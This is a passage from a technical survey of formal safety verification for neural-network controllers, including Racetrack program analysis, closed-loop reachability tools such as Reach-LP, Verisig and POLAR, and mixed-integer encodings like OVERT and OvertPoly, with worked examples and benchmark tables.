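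The same approach would suit other code that a general analyser handles poorly but a special-purpose analysis handles well. Christakis and colleagues give the example of fast hash functions, which often rely on fixed lookup tables. Their work also shows that much of the effort in a joint proof can go into the ordinary code around the network.

### The Racetrack experiment

Racetrack is a standard test problem in research on automated decision-making. A vehicle must cross a grid to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. At each step, a network chooses the acceleration, and the program updates the velocity, moves the vehicle, and checks every cell along the way for obstacles. The version that Christakis and colleagues analysed has about 400 lines of C. Its network has four fully connected layers, with 64 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. It has 9 outputs and 14 inputs, which describe the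 vehicle's position, velocity, and distances to obstacles and goals.

A run ends when the vehicle crashes, reaches a goal or has made 50 moves. For each possible starting cell, a separate analysis tries to prove two properties. The stronger is that every run from that cell reaches a goal, which also rules out a crash. The weaker is that no run from that cell crashes, though the vehicle may not have reached a goal after 50 moves. If the analysis can prove neither, a crash from that cell may be possible or the alarm may be false, and the result does not show which.

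Without any randomness, each starting cell would give exactly one run, and simulating it would settle the matter. Christakis and colleagues therefore added two kinds of noise:

- With environment noise, the program may ignore the network at any step and leave the velocity unchanged, except when the vehicle is within a set distance of an obstacle. In the main tests this distance was 3 cells.
- With network noise, the vehicle may take any acceleration to which the network might give a confidence above 0.25, not just the one with the highest confidence.

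A two-way choice at each of 50 steps allows up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) different runs from one cell, which is too many to check one by one.

The problem had 26 variants, with different maps, networks, kinds of noise and program features. The table gives the results for well-trained networks on three maps: a small one (12 × 35 cells), a big one (30 × 33) and a ring (45 × 50). Each count is the number of cells from which the vehicle provably always reaches a goal. A number after a plus sign is the number of further cells for which only crash avoidance was provable. Times are for a whole map on a 48-core machine.

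| Map | Noise | Cells, DeepSymbol | Cells, ERAN | Time, DeepSymbol | Time, ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | environment | 216 + 1 | 214 + 7 | 1 h 21 min | 43 min |
| Big | environment | 455 | 459 + 4 | 3 h 53 min | 3 h 26 min |
| Ring | environment | 499 + 6 | 485 + 71 | 2 h 58 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Small | network | 170 | 181 | 1 h 26 min | 46 min |
| Big | network | 109 | 131 | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 00 min |
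| Ring | network | 195 | 203 | 2 h 01 min | 3 h 22 min |

The small map has 233 possible starting cells, the big one about 550 and the ring about 685. Under environment noise, DeepSymbol's 216, 455 and 499 cells are roughly 93%, 83% and 73% of these totals. Under network noise, the shares fall to about 73%, 20% and 28%. Some of this drop may reflect real danger, since a vehicle that can follow the network's second choice will sometimes crash.

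Christakis and colleagues also ran Crab without either engine, so that the network could return anything. It proved neither property for any starting cell on any map. Replacing Boxes with Polyhedra, the other of Crab's two most precise domains, made no difference. This comparison is the best evidence for the method, because the program, the map and the analyser are the same in both cases, and the only thing missing is the information about the network. (It would be a mistake to read it as a comparison with the best possible rival, since an analysis that allows every acceleration at every step has little chance on a track with walls.)

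### What the two engines contributed

DeepSymbol computes intervals and tracks linear equations between neurons, so it can determine that x + (−x) is zero. ERAN ran DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation. The two performed similarly on the main question. ERAN was better at ruling out crashes. On the ring, it did so for 556 cells, against 505 for DeepSymbol, although DeepSymbol proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from slightly more cells. Under network noise, ERAN proved more cells on every map. The bounds on each confidence value matter directly in that setting, because an upper bound that is slightly too high makes the analysis include an acceleration that the vehicle could never take.

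The running times do not follow a simple pattern. ERAN took about half as long as DeepSymbol on the small map but more than one and a half times as long on the ring. Christakis and colleagues suggest running several engines in parallel and either stopping when the first one finishes or combining everything they prove. The results can be combined because each proof is sound by itself.

Analyzing one starting cell took between 8 and 19 minutes on average. The engine accounted for 16% to 37% of that time with DeepSymbol and 38% to 65% with ERAN, and the rest was spent on the C program. A faster engine could therefore have cut the total time by at most 37% with DeepSymbol and 65% with ERAN.

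### Weaker networks and a safeguard in the code

Christakis and colleagues graded each network by its average reward over 100 runs. A good network earned more than 70% of the maximum, a moderate one about 50% and a poor one about 30%. The analysis proved fewer cells safe for moderate networks than for good ones, and fewer still for poor ones. Part of this drop must be because badly trained networks do cause crashes.

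One exception was that, on the big map, the analysis proved crash avoidance alone more often for the poor network than for the moderate one. Christakis and colleagues suspect this is because the training penalised crashing more than getting stuck. A network may learn to keep away from walls before it learns to go anywhere. A vehicle can avoid crashes and still get stuck, so a proof of crash avoidance is no evidence that it does its job.

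A further test added a safeguard to the program. Before each move, the program simulates the vehicle a few steps ahead, calling the network again at each step. If the simulation predicts a crash, the program reverses the acceleration the network has just chosen. The safeguard is like a shield, a component that blocks a learned controller's dangerous actions, except that it is written as ordinary code.

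Christakis and colleagues tested lookahead of one and three steps on the small map, with a moderately trained network. Some additional cells became provable. A few were provable with one step but not with three, presumably because analyzing the extra code lost more precision than the extra lookahead gained. The time for the whole map rose from 2 hours 28 minutes without lookahead to 8 hours 5 minutes with one step and 9 hours 30 minutes with three, while the engine's share of that time fell from 45% to about 11%.

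A joint analysis has the clearest advantage over checking the network alone when the surrounding program contains a safeguard against the network's bad outputs. Many real controllers have such safeguards, such as speed limiters or fallback rules. The safeguard makes the system safer without changing the network, so an open-loop check would give the same result with or without it. Only an analysis that includes the program can account for the added safety.

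### How far the result extends

Racetrack is much simpler than driving. Its map consists of cells, and the program stores position, velocity, acceleration and distance as integers. Christakis and colleagues chose integers partly because Crab, like most program analysers, has difficulty with floating-point arithmetic. A thin layer of code converts the integers to scaled decimal numbers for the network and converts the network's output to one of a few discrete actions. Real control code computes with decimal numbers throughout, so its analyser would have to handle floating-point arithmetic.

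Whole numbers also make it easier to enumerate the states. There may be 2⁵⁰ runs from a cell, but many of them pass through the same states. A state is a position and a velocity, so a map with a few hundred open cells cannot have very many. A search that remembers visited states and runs the network once in each could probably decide every starting cell exactly, without any engine or false alarms. Bak and Tran did something similar for ACAS Xu after rounding the state to a grid. The Racetrack results are therefore good evidence that the joint analysis is precise, but weaker evidence that it succeeds where enumeration fails.

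Each analysis starts from a single cell, as many test environments for learned controllers do. At the first step, the engine receives a point rather than a region, and the sets grow only as noise accumulates. A proof for an aircraft would have to start from a range of distances, angles and speeds. The bounds would be looser from the start, and the experiment does not show how much precision would remain after 50 steps. The networks are also small. Current engines handle far larger ones, but the analyser would still call the engine many times in every loop.

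A last difference is that the program simulates the vehicle's motion as well as containing the controller. The function that moves the vehicle is also written in C, so Crab can analyse it. A real car's software does not define how the car moves, so a proof needs a separate description of the motion, normally differential equations.

### Treating the network as ordinary code

The network can itself be translated into C, with only a few lines of arithmetic per layer, so a special engine for it seems unnecessary. A single tool could then analyze the whole program, with no conversion between domains that might make the proof fail. Software verifiers also model the computer's rounding exactly, which the engines inside most robustness verifiers do not.

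Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested this idea on eight established software verifiers. They wrote 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks, and gave each tool 15 minutes of computing time per program. On average, a tool answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest.

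The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42% of the problems on average. For complete networks, the rate was below 10% in every category. In the category closest to Racetrack, with small controllers trained by reinforcement learning, seven of the eight tools solved none of the 296 problems, and the eighth, CBMC, solved 80. All 121 of CBMC's wrong answers over the whole collection were reports of errors that did not exist, which are inconvenient but do not endanger anyone. Only one tool, PeSCo, made the more serious mistake of declaring a faulty program safe, which it did ten times.

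The results are poor partly because every ReLU is a branch in the code, so a network with 128 ReLUs has up to 2¹²⁸ paths. Software verifiers, unlike bounding engines, were not designed for programs that branch on nearly every line.

Progress since then has been uneven. In the main comparison, the 2024 version of ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, the most of any tool that made no mistakes. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

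The comparison is not entirely fair to the software verifiers, because following the computer's arithmetic exactly may be harder than the problem most robustness verifiers solve, in which the network computes with real numbers and never rounds. Still, each of these tasks involved far less than a Racetrack analysis, which calls a network up to 50 times within a loop. For now, the results favour the approach of Christakis and colleagues, who analysed the program and the network with separate tools, each made for its task. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt branch and bound and linear bounds from neural-network verifiers to floating-point arithmetic.

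### Later work on code and network together

Another approach analyzes the network together with a planning model, which lists the actions available in each situation and their effects. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes one such method that Vinzent and colleagues published in 2022. It uses predicate abstraction, in which the user supplies yes-or-no conditions and the method groups states with the same answers. For the cart, the conditions might be "x is negative" and "x is beyond 1". The method then works out which groups the system can reach when the network chooses the actions. The system is safe if no reachable group contains an unsafe state.

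On problems from the planning literature, with added unsafe conditions and actions with uncertain effects, the method did better than predicate abstraction that ignores the network. This is consistent with how Crab failed on Racetrack when used by itself. The method also applied more widely than listing every state. Its main drawback, according to the review, is that someone has to think of the conditions. Most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

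In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues still described programming-language support for verifying systems with embedded networks as a "nascent field". Much of the work they survey divides the proof instead of running one analysis over everything. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, sets out the division in three parts:

1. The network satisfies some condition on its inputs and outputs.
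2. Any network that satisfies it also satisfies a matching condition in the program's own terms, once the program has converted the inputs and outputs.
3. Any component that satisfies the matching condition makes the whole program safe.

A robustness verifier handles only the first part, and the last usually needs a proof assistant. The second and third parts hold for any network that meets the condition, so they remain valid after retraining if the new network still meets it.

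With neuro-aware analysis, nobody has to invent a condition, because the analyser computes what the network may receive and return at every call. But the proof covers only one network in one program, so the whole analysis has to run again after retraining. For a map like the ring, that takes several more hours on 48 cores.

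## Calling the verifier at each control step of a physical system

For plants described by differential equations, control engineers use reachability tools, which are programs that compute how a whole set of states evolves at once. The work can therefore be divided as in the previous section, with a reachability tool in place of the program analyser.

### The basic loop and how it fails

The analysis starts from a set X₀ that contains every possible starting state. At each control step t it does two things:

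1. The bounding engine takes the current state set Xₜ and returns a set Uₜ that contains every action the network can choose there.
2. The reachability tool moves Xₜ through the plant under the actions in Uₜ, and returns a set Xₜ₊₁ that contains every state that can result.

Xₜ₊₁ is then the engine's next input, and the proof succeeds if no Xₜ up to the horizon overlaps the unsafe set.

For the cart, the first step produces the same false alarm as in the previous section. From X₀ = [−1, 1] the engine returns U₀ = [−0.5, 0.5], so X₁ = [−1.5, 1.5], which extends past the end of the track.

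The overestimate grows at the second step. The network's output ranges over [−0.75, 0.75] for states in [−1.5, 1.5], which gives X₂ = [−2.25, 2.25]. In general, if the state set is [−r, r], the output range is [−r/2, r/2], so each step multiplies the bound by 1.5. After t steps, the computed set extends to 1.5ᵗ, while the true set extends to only 0.5ᵗ. After five steps, these bounds are about 7.6 and 0.03.

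The cause is again that the set U₀ does not record which state each action belongs to, so the reachability tool has to consider every action in every state. Everett calls this excessively conservative, since no ordinary controller would apply both of its extreme actions in the same state.

The error in the bound is largest when the controller is best. Suppose the network computed −x instead of −x/2, so that the cart returned to the mark in a single step. The same analysis would give X₁ = [−2, 2], and the bound would double at every step. Because the analysis ignores the link between state and action, a correction widens the bound as much as a disturbance of the same size would, and a stronger correction widens it more.

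### Passing on linear bounds

Linear bounds keep the link. On [−1, 1], the engine has already shown that

−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.25.

Adding x throughout, before evaluating anything, gives

0.5x − 0.25 ≤ x + N(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.25,

and therefore X₁ = [−0.75, 0.75]. The false alarm is gone. The margin of 0.25 shrinks in proportion to the state set, so each step now multiplies the bound by 0.75, and after five steps it is 0.24. That is still well above the true 0.03, but X₁ lies inside X₀, which is enough to prove the cart safe at every horizon.

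The difference comes from the order of the arithmetic. The plant contributes a coefficient of 1 and the controller a coefficient of −0.5. Adding them before bounding gives 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, which loses the minus sign and gives 1.5.

An engine that tunes its slopes to get the tightest output range can also make the closed-loop bound looser. The other pair of linear bounds from the first section, −0.25x ± 0.25, gives the network's exact range, whereas −0.5x ± 0.25 overstates it. But in the closed loop, −0.25x ± 0.25 gives 0.75x ± 0.25, so X₁ = [−1, 1] and the bound never shrinks.

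Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, worked this out for plants of the form

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c + ω,

where A and B are known matrices, c is a known input and ω is a disturbance within stated limits. The network may also read a noisy measurement of the state. To find how far the next state set extends in some direction a, the method looks at the sign of each entry of aB, which shows whether a larger action pushes the state further that way. It takes the network's upper linear bound where the sign is positive and the lower one where it is negative. Substituting these into the plant leaves a single linear function of the state, whose coefficient (when the network reads the full state) is a(A + BΥ), with Υ the slopes of the chosen bounds. Maximising that function over Xₜ is a linear program, and over a box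 there is a formula for the answer.

Everett compares this method, Reach-LP, with others on a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration the network sets. The network has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons each. The error is the ratio of the computed box's size to that of the smallest box containing the simulated states, minus one.

| Method | How it treats network and plant | Time (seconds) | Error |
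|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | together, with linear bounds | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, start set in 16 pieces | together, with linear bounds | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together, with semidefinite programming | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, start set in 16 pieces | together, with semidefinite programming | 670.26 | 12 |

The first two rows are the most informative, because both methods get their bounds on the network from CROWN. Keeping the link cut the error about 400-fold and cost no extra time. An error of 1,590 would still be useless for most proofs, though, and it took splitting to bring it down to 34. (Semidefinite programming is a slower and more precise kind of optimisation. With splitting, linear bounds beat its unsplit version on both time and error.)

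### What splitting the start set recovers

The network's action hardly varies within a narrow piece of the start set, so ignoring which action belongs to which state loosens the bounds only slightly. Splitting the cart's start set into four equal pieces and using plain intervals gives X₁ = [−0.75, 0.75], the same as linear bounds without splitting.

The benefit of splitting shrinks with each step, however, because intervals still lose the link inside each piece and every piece becomes 1.5 times as wide. The proof lasts three steps with four pieces, five with eight, and seven with sixteen. The number of pieces needed therefore grows exponentially with the horizon, unless the tool splits again along the way. Two pieces were enough for an unlimited horizon in the previous section because the analyser called the engine separately on each half in every iteration of the loop.

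Splitting works better with linear bounds. Once the cart's start set is split at zero, the linear bounds become exact, and so does every later set.

### Plants that keep moving between control steps

A typical digital controller reads the state at regular intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and holds its action constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold. The plant keeps moving between readings and could hit something, so the reachability tool has to enclose the whole motion.

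Many tools do this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial, here in the starting state and the time, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. To advance by a short time, the tool first builds an approximate solution by repeatedly integrating the plant's equation. It then guesses an error interval and integrates once more with the guess included. If the resulting error fits inside the guess, the guess is valid. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger one. The sequence of enclosures over time is called a flowpipe.

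Suppose the cart reads its position x₀ once a second and travels at speed N(x₀) until the next reading. Its position after τ seconds is then

x(τ) = x₀ + τ·(−0.5x₀ + [−0.25, 0.25]),

which covers every moment of that second and at τ = 1 gives 0.5x₀ ± 0.25, as before. The link survives because x₀ is still a symbol in the formula when the tool combines the terms.

CROWN-Reach calls a neural-network verifier at each control step, extending the methods of α,β-CROWN to controllers. Its developers at the University of Illinois describe it in a report on an annual friendly competition for closed-loop tools (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CROWN or α-CROWN computes linear bounds on the network, and Flow*, an established reachability tool, computes Taylor models of the plant. CROWN-Reach combines the bounds and the models symbolically. It also uses branch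 and bound to split the state set and a sampling routine to search for real violations.

Shen and Chou describe these tools less favourably in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. They say that earlier combinations, including CROWN-Reach, typically convert the Taylor model to plain intervals before calling the engine, which discards the model's record of how the state variables depend on each other. Both descriptions could be accurate if the engine receives a box but returns linear functions that the tool then substitutes symbolically. The paper on CROWN-Reach's algorithm was still in preparation in 2026.

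Shen and Chou's own tool makes the upper and lower linear bounds parallel. Together they form one linear function plus an interval, which is already a Taylor model, so the tool doesn't need to convert between linear bounds and Taylor models. They ran it on six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. After 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the enclosure of the positions was on average 1.37 times as large as the region covered by 100,000 simulated runs. Long horizons remained difficult. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume covered by sampled runs at the standard horizon, and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These medians exclude runs whose bounds became infinite, which made up 42% of runs without splitting.

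### Following only the faces of a box

immrax takes another route, which Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, describe. It replaces a plant that has n state variables with an "embedding system" that has 2n, a lower and an upper bound for each. A single simulated path of the embedding system then encloses every path of the plant that starts within the initial bounds.

A continuous path can leave a box only through one of its faces. To calculate how fast the upper bound on a variable must move, immrax therefore uses only the states where that variable is at its upper bound and the others are anywhere within their bounds. For a cart that steers continuously, this face is the single point x = r. The network outputs a speed of −r/2 there, so the upper bound moves inward, and even interval bounds raise no false alarm.

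With several state variables, a face contains many states, so the link between state and action matters again. immrax handles this link much as Everett and colleagues do. It takes linear bounds on the network from CROWN and adds the controller's slopes to the plant's before multiplying either by an interval. Harapanahalli and colleagues call this step vital for capturing how the controller stabilises the plant.

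The method is fast enough to run on hundreds of pieces of the start set at once. For a vehicle model with four state variables, immrax processed 625 pieces in 0.095 seconds on a graphics processor, while the same group's earlier tool took 27 seconds. On quadrotor dynamics, however, Shen and Chou found immrax's enclosures much looser than their own, and up to 95% of immrax's became infinite. immrax also assumes that the controller acts continuously. According to Sasaki and colleagues, its developers ignored sample-and-hold in the 2026 competition, so their proofs there concern a slightly different system from the benchmark's.

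### Five networks and the code around them

The controllers so far consisted of one network that reads the state and outputs the action. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, studied a more realistic controller, the neural version of ACAS Xu. They analysed the whole system because engineers can rarely write a complete specification for a network. Instead, engineers have a set of examples, which specifies the correct behaviour only at isolated points.

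In the study, both aircraft are assumed to be at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks matter. Every second, the controller selects one of the five according to its last advisory. Pre-processing code converts the intruder's position into a distance and an angle and scales the inputs. Post-processing code picks the advisory with the lowest score. The new advisory takes effect one second after the reading it is based on, to allow for the controller's computing time.

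The analysis keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a box of states and the advisory in force. For each pair and each second, it does the following:

1. DynIBEX, a reachability tool, encloses the aircraft's motion under that advisory in ten shorter steps. It returns boxes for the whole second, which the analysis checks for collisions, and a tighter box for the end of it.
2. Interval arithmetic carries the box from the start of the second through the pre-processing.
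3. ReluVal, a robustness verifier, bounds the five scores of the network that belongs to the current advisory.
4. Interval arithmetic determines which advisories could have the lowest score, and the end box forms a new pair with each of them.

An advisory is one of only five values, so the analysis can list the possible ones exactly instead of enclosing them in an interval of turn rates. It still loses some of the link between state and advisory, because if two advisories are possible, it pairs each with the entire box, including states from which the network would never choose that advisory. The number of pairs could also grow fivefold every second. Clavière and colleagues prevented this by repeatedly merging the two closest boxes with the same advisory until five pairs were left, which saves time but loosens the enclosure.

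The study analysed a case that begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet of the ownship and lasts up to 20 seconds. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The possible starting positions form a circle around the ownship, so a single box containing them all would have been useless because it would also contain the collision at the centre. The study therefore used 198,764 small cells. When the proof failed for a cell, it split that cell into eight, and it could split each of the resulting cells once more.

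In about 12 days on a 24-core machine, the analysis proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was about 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% for those approaching from other directions. Clavière and colleagues did not search for counterexamples, so the remaining 9.7% may contain real collisions, false alarms or both. They suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more dependable controller whenever an encounter begins in one of the unproved cells.

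This result does not conflict with the collisions that Bak and Tran later found in the same family of networks, because the worst of those involved a much slower ownship and began about ten miles out. It also has the advantage that DynIBEX covers every moment, whereas their analysis checked for collisions only once per second.

### Translating the network instead

All of these methods must pass sets between two tools that represent sets differently. A competing approach avoids this by expressing the network in the form the control tool already uses, instead of using a robustness verifier.

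*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) argued that the verifiers of the time could not easily be extended to closed loops. Those verifiers handled piecewise-linear constraints, which can describe a ReLU network but not most plants. An engineer could train a second ReLU network to imitate the plant, but it is unclear how a proof about the imitation would relate to the plant. Reachability tools already handle nonlinear equations, so it makes sense to turn the network into equations.

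Verisig does this for networks that use the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of ReLU. The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so it can be written in terms of the sigmoid's own value. Now let g(s) = σ(s·z), where s is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. Then

g(0) = 0.5 and dg/ds = z·g·(1 − g),

and at s = 1 the value of g is exactly σ(z). For z = 1, g starts at 0.5 and climbs to 0.73. Evaluating a neuron has become a matter of solving a simple differential equation.

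The whole network becomes a hybrid system, which follows one set of differential equations (a mode) for a while and then jumps to another. All the neurons in a layer evolve together until s = 1. The jump then multiplies their values by the next layer's weights and resets each g to 0.5 and s to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables. The translation is exact, and the only approximation comes from Flow*, which computes the reachable sets of the network and the plant as a single hybrid system.

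Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to climb a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the property was that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The network behaves so differently across that range that the analysis had to split it into 13 intervals. Verisig proved the property on 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. It could not prove it on the thirteenth, and a simulation from −0.6 earned a reward of 88, so the property is false on that interval. In a second test, Verisig proved that a quadrotor with six state variables stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path. The set of starting states was split into 16 pieces, which took 11 to 59 minutes each.

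Later tools also use a single representation for the network and the plant, but they don't convert the network into differential equations. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by a polynomial in factors that each range over [−1, 1]. In the simplest case the polynomial is linear. Suppose the cart's state is x = a. Each ReLU becomes a linear function of a plus an error term with its own new factor, b or c, and the network's output is −½a − ⅛b + ⅛c. The next state is ½a − ⅛b + ⅛c, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This preserves the link between state and action because the same a appears in both, so the a terms partly cancel when the plant adds them. CORA passes these sets through the layers and then the plant, and can refine its treatment of individual neurons when the result is too loose.

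*POLAR* (2021) propagates Taylor models through each layer. A ReLU has no Taylor polynomial at its corner, so POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. On [−1, 1], the quadratic Bernstein polynomial for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)²/4, which is never too low and at most 0.25 too high. With this approximation, the two squares in the cart's network combine to exactly −0.5x, with an error of at most 0.125 either way. The next state then lies within ±0.625, compared with ±0.75 from linear bounds.

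POLAR also limits the wrapping effect, a second source of looseness that is separate from the link between state and action. If a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, a square set keeps its size. But if the tool draws a new upright box around the set each time, the box's sides grow by a factor of √2 per step and are 16 times too long after eight steps. A network's weight matrices can have the same effect on the error intervals. POLAR keeps those errors as symbols so that it can multiply successive matrices together before evaluating anything. In the example, the eight rotations combine into a full turn, so the box doesn't grow.

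The objection in *Verisig* was fair for the verifiers of 2018, which returned a verdict on linear constraints. It is weaker against a bounding engine that returns linear functions, because the reachability tool can substitute them into any plant it can handle. Taylor models can still be more precise, as the quadratic for ReLU shows, but they need more computation. According to Shen and Chou, the number of terms in a Taylor model grows combinatorially with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial, and high-degree models scale poorly to large networks. Linear Taylor models take little computation, but they fix the approximation of each neuron before considering the later layers, and CROWN's backward pass often gives much tighter bounds. The best choice therefore depends on whether the network is large or the plant strongly nonlinear, and the tools' scores on shared benchmarks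 are a better guide than this argument alone. Li and colleagues also avoid the handover between tools by writing the plant's equations into the same computation graph as the network, so that the bounding engine processes both.

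## Putting the plant inside the verifier

A discrete-time plant is a formula for the next state, and a bounding engine can process a formula as easily as a network. If the engine accepts the plant's equations, it can bound the plant and the network together, without passing results between tools. For example, it can treat x⁺ = x + N(x) as one function of x and bound it like a network with an unusual last layer.

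### A graph of operations

Li and colleagues describe the functions that α,β-CROWN accepts as computation graphs. Each node is an input, a constant or an elementary operation such as addition, multiplication or ReLU. Arrows carry results between nodes and never form a loop. The function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, for example, is a chain of four operations: double, subtract 1, apply ReLU, add 3. A neural network is a larger graph of the same kind, and so is a plant equation. To join them, the user connects the network's output to the plant's command input.

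The engine needs only a sound linear relaxation of each operation, which is a pair of linear functions that bound the operation's result from below and above over the range of inputs it can receive. The backward pass from the first section then works as before, whatever the operations are.

For a sine, the relaxation depends on which way the curve bends. Between 0 and π it bends downward, so the chord between the ends of the range is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. Between −π and 0 the reverse is true. If the range includes both sides of zero, both bounds are tangents.

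A product needs a little algebra. Suppose x is at least l and y is at least m. Then (x − l)(y − m) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ m·x + l·y − l·m,

which is linear in x and y. The other three corners of the box give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid, as is any weighted average of the two upper ones.

These two operations are enough for a simple car, the Unicycle benchmark, whose state is its position (x₁, x₂), heading x₃ and speed x₄. In steps of 0.2 seconds, the first coordinate becomes

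x₁ + 0.2·x₄·cos x₃.

The engine relaxes the cosine and the product in the same graph as the network's ReLUs, because the network determines how heading and speed change. α,β-CROWN also has relaxations for division, powers, exponentials, logarithms and most common activation functions. Users write the whole loop in PyTorch, which many engineers use to train their networks. The search for counterexamples also works on the whole loop, since it can follow a gradient through the plant as well as the network.

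### The cart as one function

In the cart's graph, x affects x⁺ both directly and through the network, and the backward pass adds the coefficients from both paths. With slopes of ½, the result is the same as when the engine passed its linear bounds to a separate tool: x⁺ lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so it stays in [−0.75, 0.75], which is on the track. Splitting at x = 0 tightens this to the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5].

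The advantage of a single graph appears when the engine tunes its slopes. Let s be the slope of the lower line for both ReLUs. Repeating the calculation with s in place of ½ gives

(0.75 − s/2)x − 0.25 ≤ x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − s/2)x + 0.25,

so |x⁺| is at most 1 − s/2. An engine that sees only the network would choose s = 0, the choice that gave only |x⁺| ≤ 1 in the previous section. An engine that sees the whole loop would choose s = 1. The network's own output bound then widens to [−1, 1], twice the true range, yet the bound on x⁺ is exactly [−0.5, 0.5] without any splitting.

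### Unrolling the loop

To cover several control steps, the user unrolls the graph by copying it once per step and connecting each copy's next-state output to the following copy's state input. The unrolled graph is one deep function from the starting state x₀ (and any disturbances) to the state x_T, and the engine can bound this function in a single backward pass.

Unrolling keeps the relations between state variables that a step-by-step analysis with boxes discards at every step, causing the wrapping effect. In an unrolled graph, the engine combines all the steps before it computes a box. The cart gains nothing from unrolling because it has only one state variable. With slopes of ½, two steps give |x₂| ≤ 0.5625 with or without unrolling.

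Longer graphs are harder to bound. Every relaxation needs a range for its inputs, and at later steps those ranges come from bounds that are already loose, so the relaxations are looser too. If the engine computes each range with its own backward pass to the start, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Each step also adds unstable neurons and nonlinear plant terms, any of which may need splitting.

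This can soon become a limit, as it did for an emergency braking system. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak replaced the car's camera with a network that generates an image from the distance to an obstacle, then unrolled the loop and bounded it with α,β-CROWN. Unrolling more steps proved more starting states safe, but they reported no more than three. According to Akinwande and colleagues, three steps left 3,868 of 10,000 cells of the state space undecided for one convolutional controller that runs 20 times a second.

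### Exact encodings: OVERT and OvertPoly

The first tools to treat a nonlinear plant and its network jointly in this way did not use linear bound propagation for the final answer. They wrote both as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1, and gave it to a general optimisation program. A ReLU y = max(x, 0), with x between l < 0 and u > 0, becomes

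y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), with z either 0 or 1.

If z = 1, the constraints force y = x, and if z = 0, they force y = 0. The encoding is exact, so for the cart it gives [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and the true halved set after any number of steps. However, it needs one binary variable for each unstable neuron in each copy of the network. Five steps of the cart can need ten binary variables, which have up to 1,024 combinations. The solver can discard most of these without checking each one, but the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

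The plant usually isn't piecewise linear, so it has to be enclosed between piecewise-linear functions. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) first breaks each equation into operations on one variable. For instance, the product xy of two positive numbers becomes exp(log x + log y). It then bounds each curve with chords on one side and tangents on the other, placing the joints so that the area between the bound and the curve is as small as possible. More joints give tighter bounds but a larger program. Finally, it moves the bounds apart by a small margin to guard against rounding errors.

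Such bounds consist of maxima and minima of linear functions, which verifiers for ReLU networks can also handle. Sidrane and colleagues first tried one such verifier, Reluplex, but found the mixed-integer program faster.

OVERT can advance through time in two ways. Concrete reachability computes a box after every step and starts the next step from that box, which is fast but increasingly loose. Symbolic reachability unrolls the loop over several steps and computes a box only at the end, which is much tighter, but each further step adds about as many constraints as the last. OVERT alternates between the two, so a run of 20 steps might restart from a tight box at steps 5, 15 and 20. It can also skip the boxes and use the solver to check directly whether an unsafe state is reachable at step t. This loses less precision because it doesn't approximate the reachable set with a simple shape.

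Breaking equations into one-variable pieces hides how the pieces fit together. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) introduced OvertPoly, which instead represents each plant term geometrically. For x₄·cos x₃ in the car model, OvertPoly lays a grid over the possible headings and speeds and stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point. It then divides each grid cell into triangles and interpolates between their corners. This produces a polyhedral enclosure, which consists of lower and upper surfaces made of flat facets, with the true function between them. Terms with more variables need the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles.

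In the mixed-integer program, binary variables select the triangle that contains the current state. When OvertPoly bounds a variable, it also leaves out every part of the plant that the variable does not depend on. In a cruise-control benchmark with six state variables, each update uses only two or three of them, and leaving out the rest cut the time from 186 seconds to 12.

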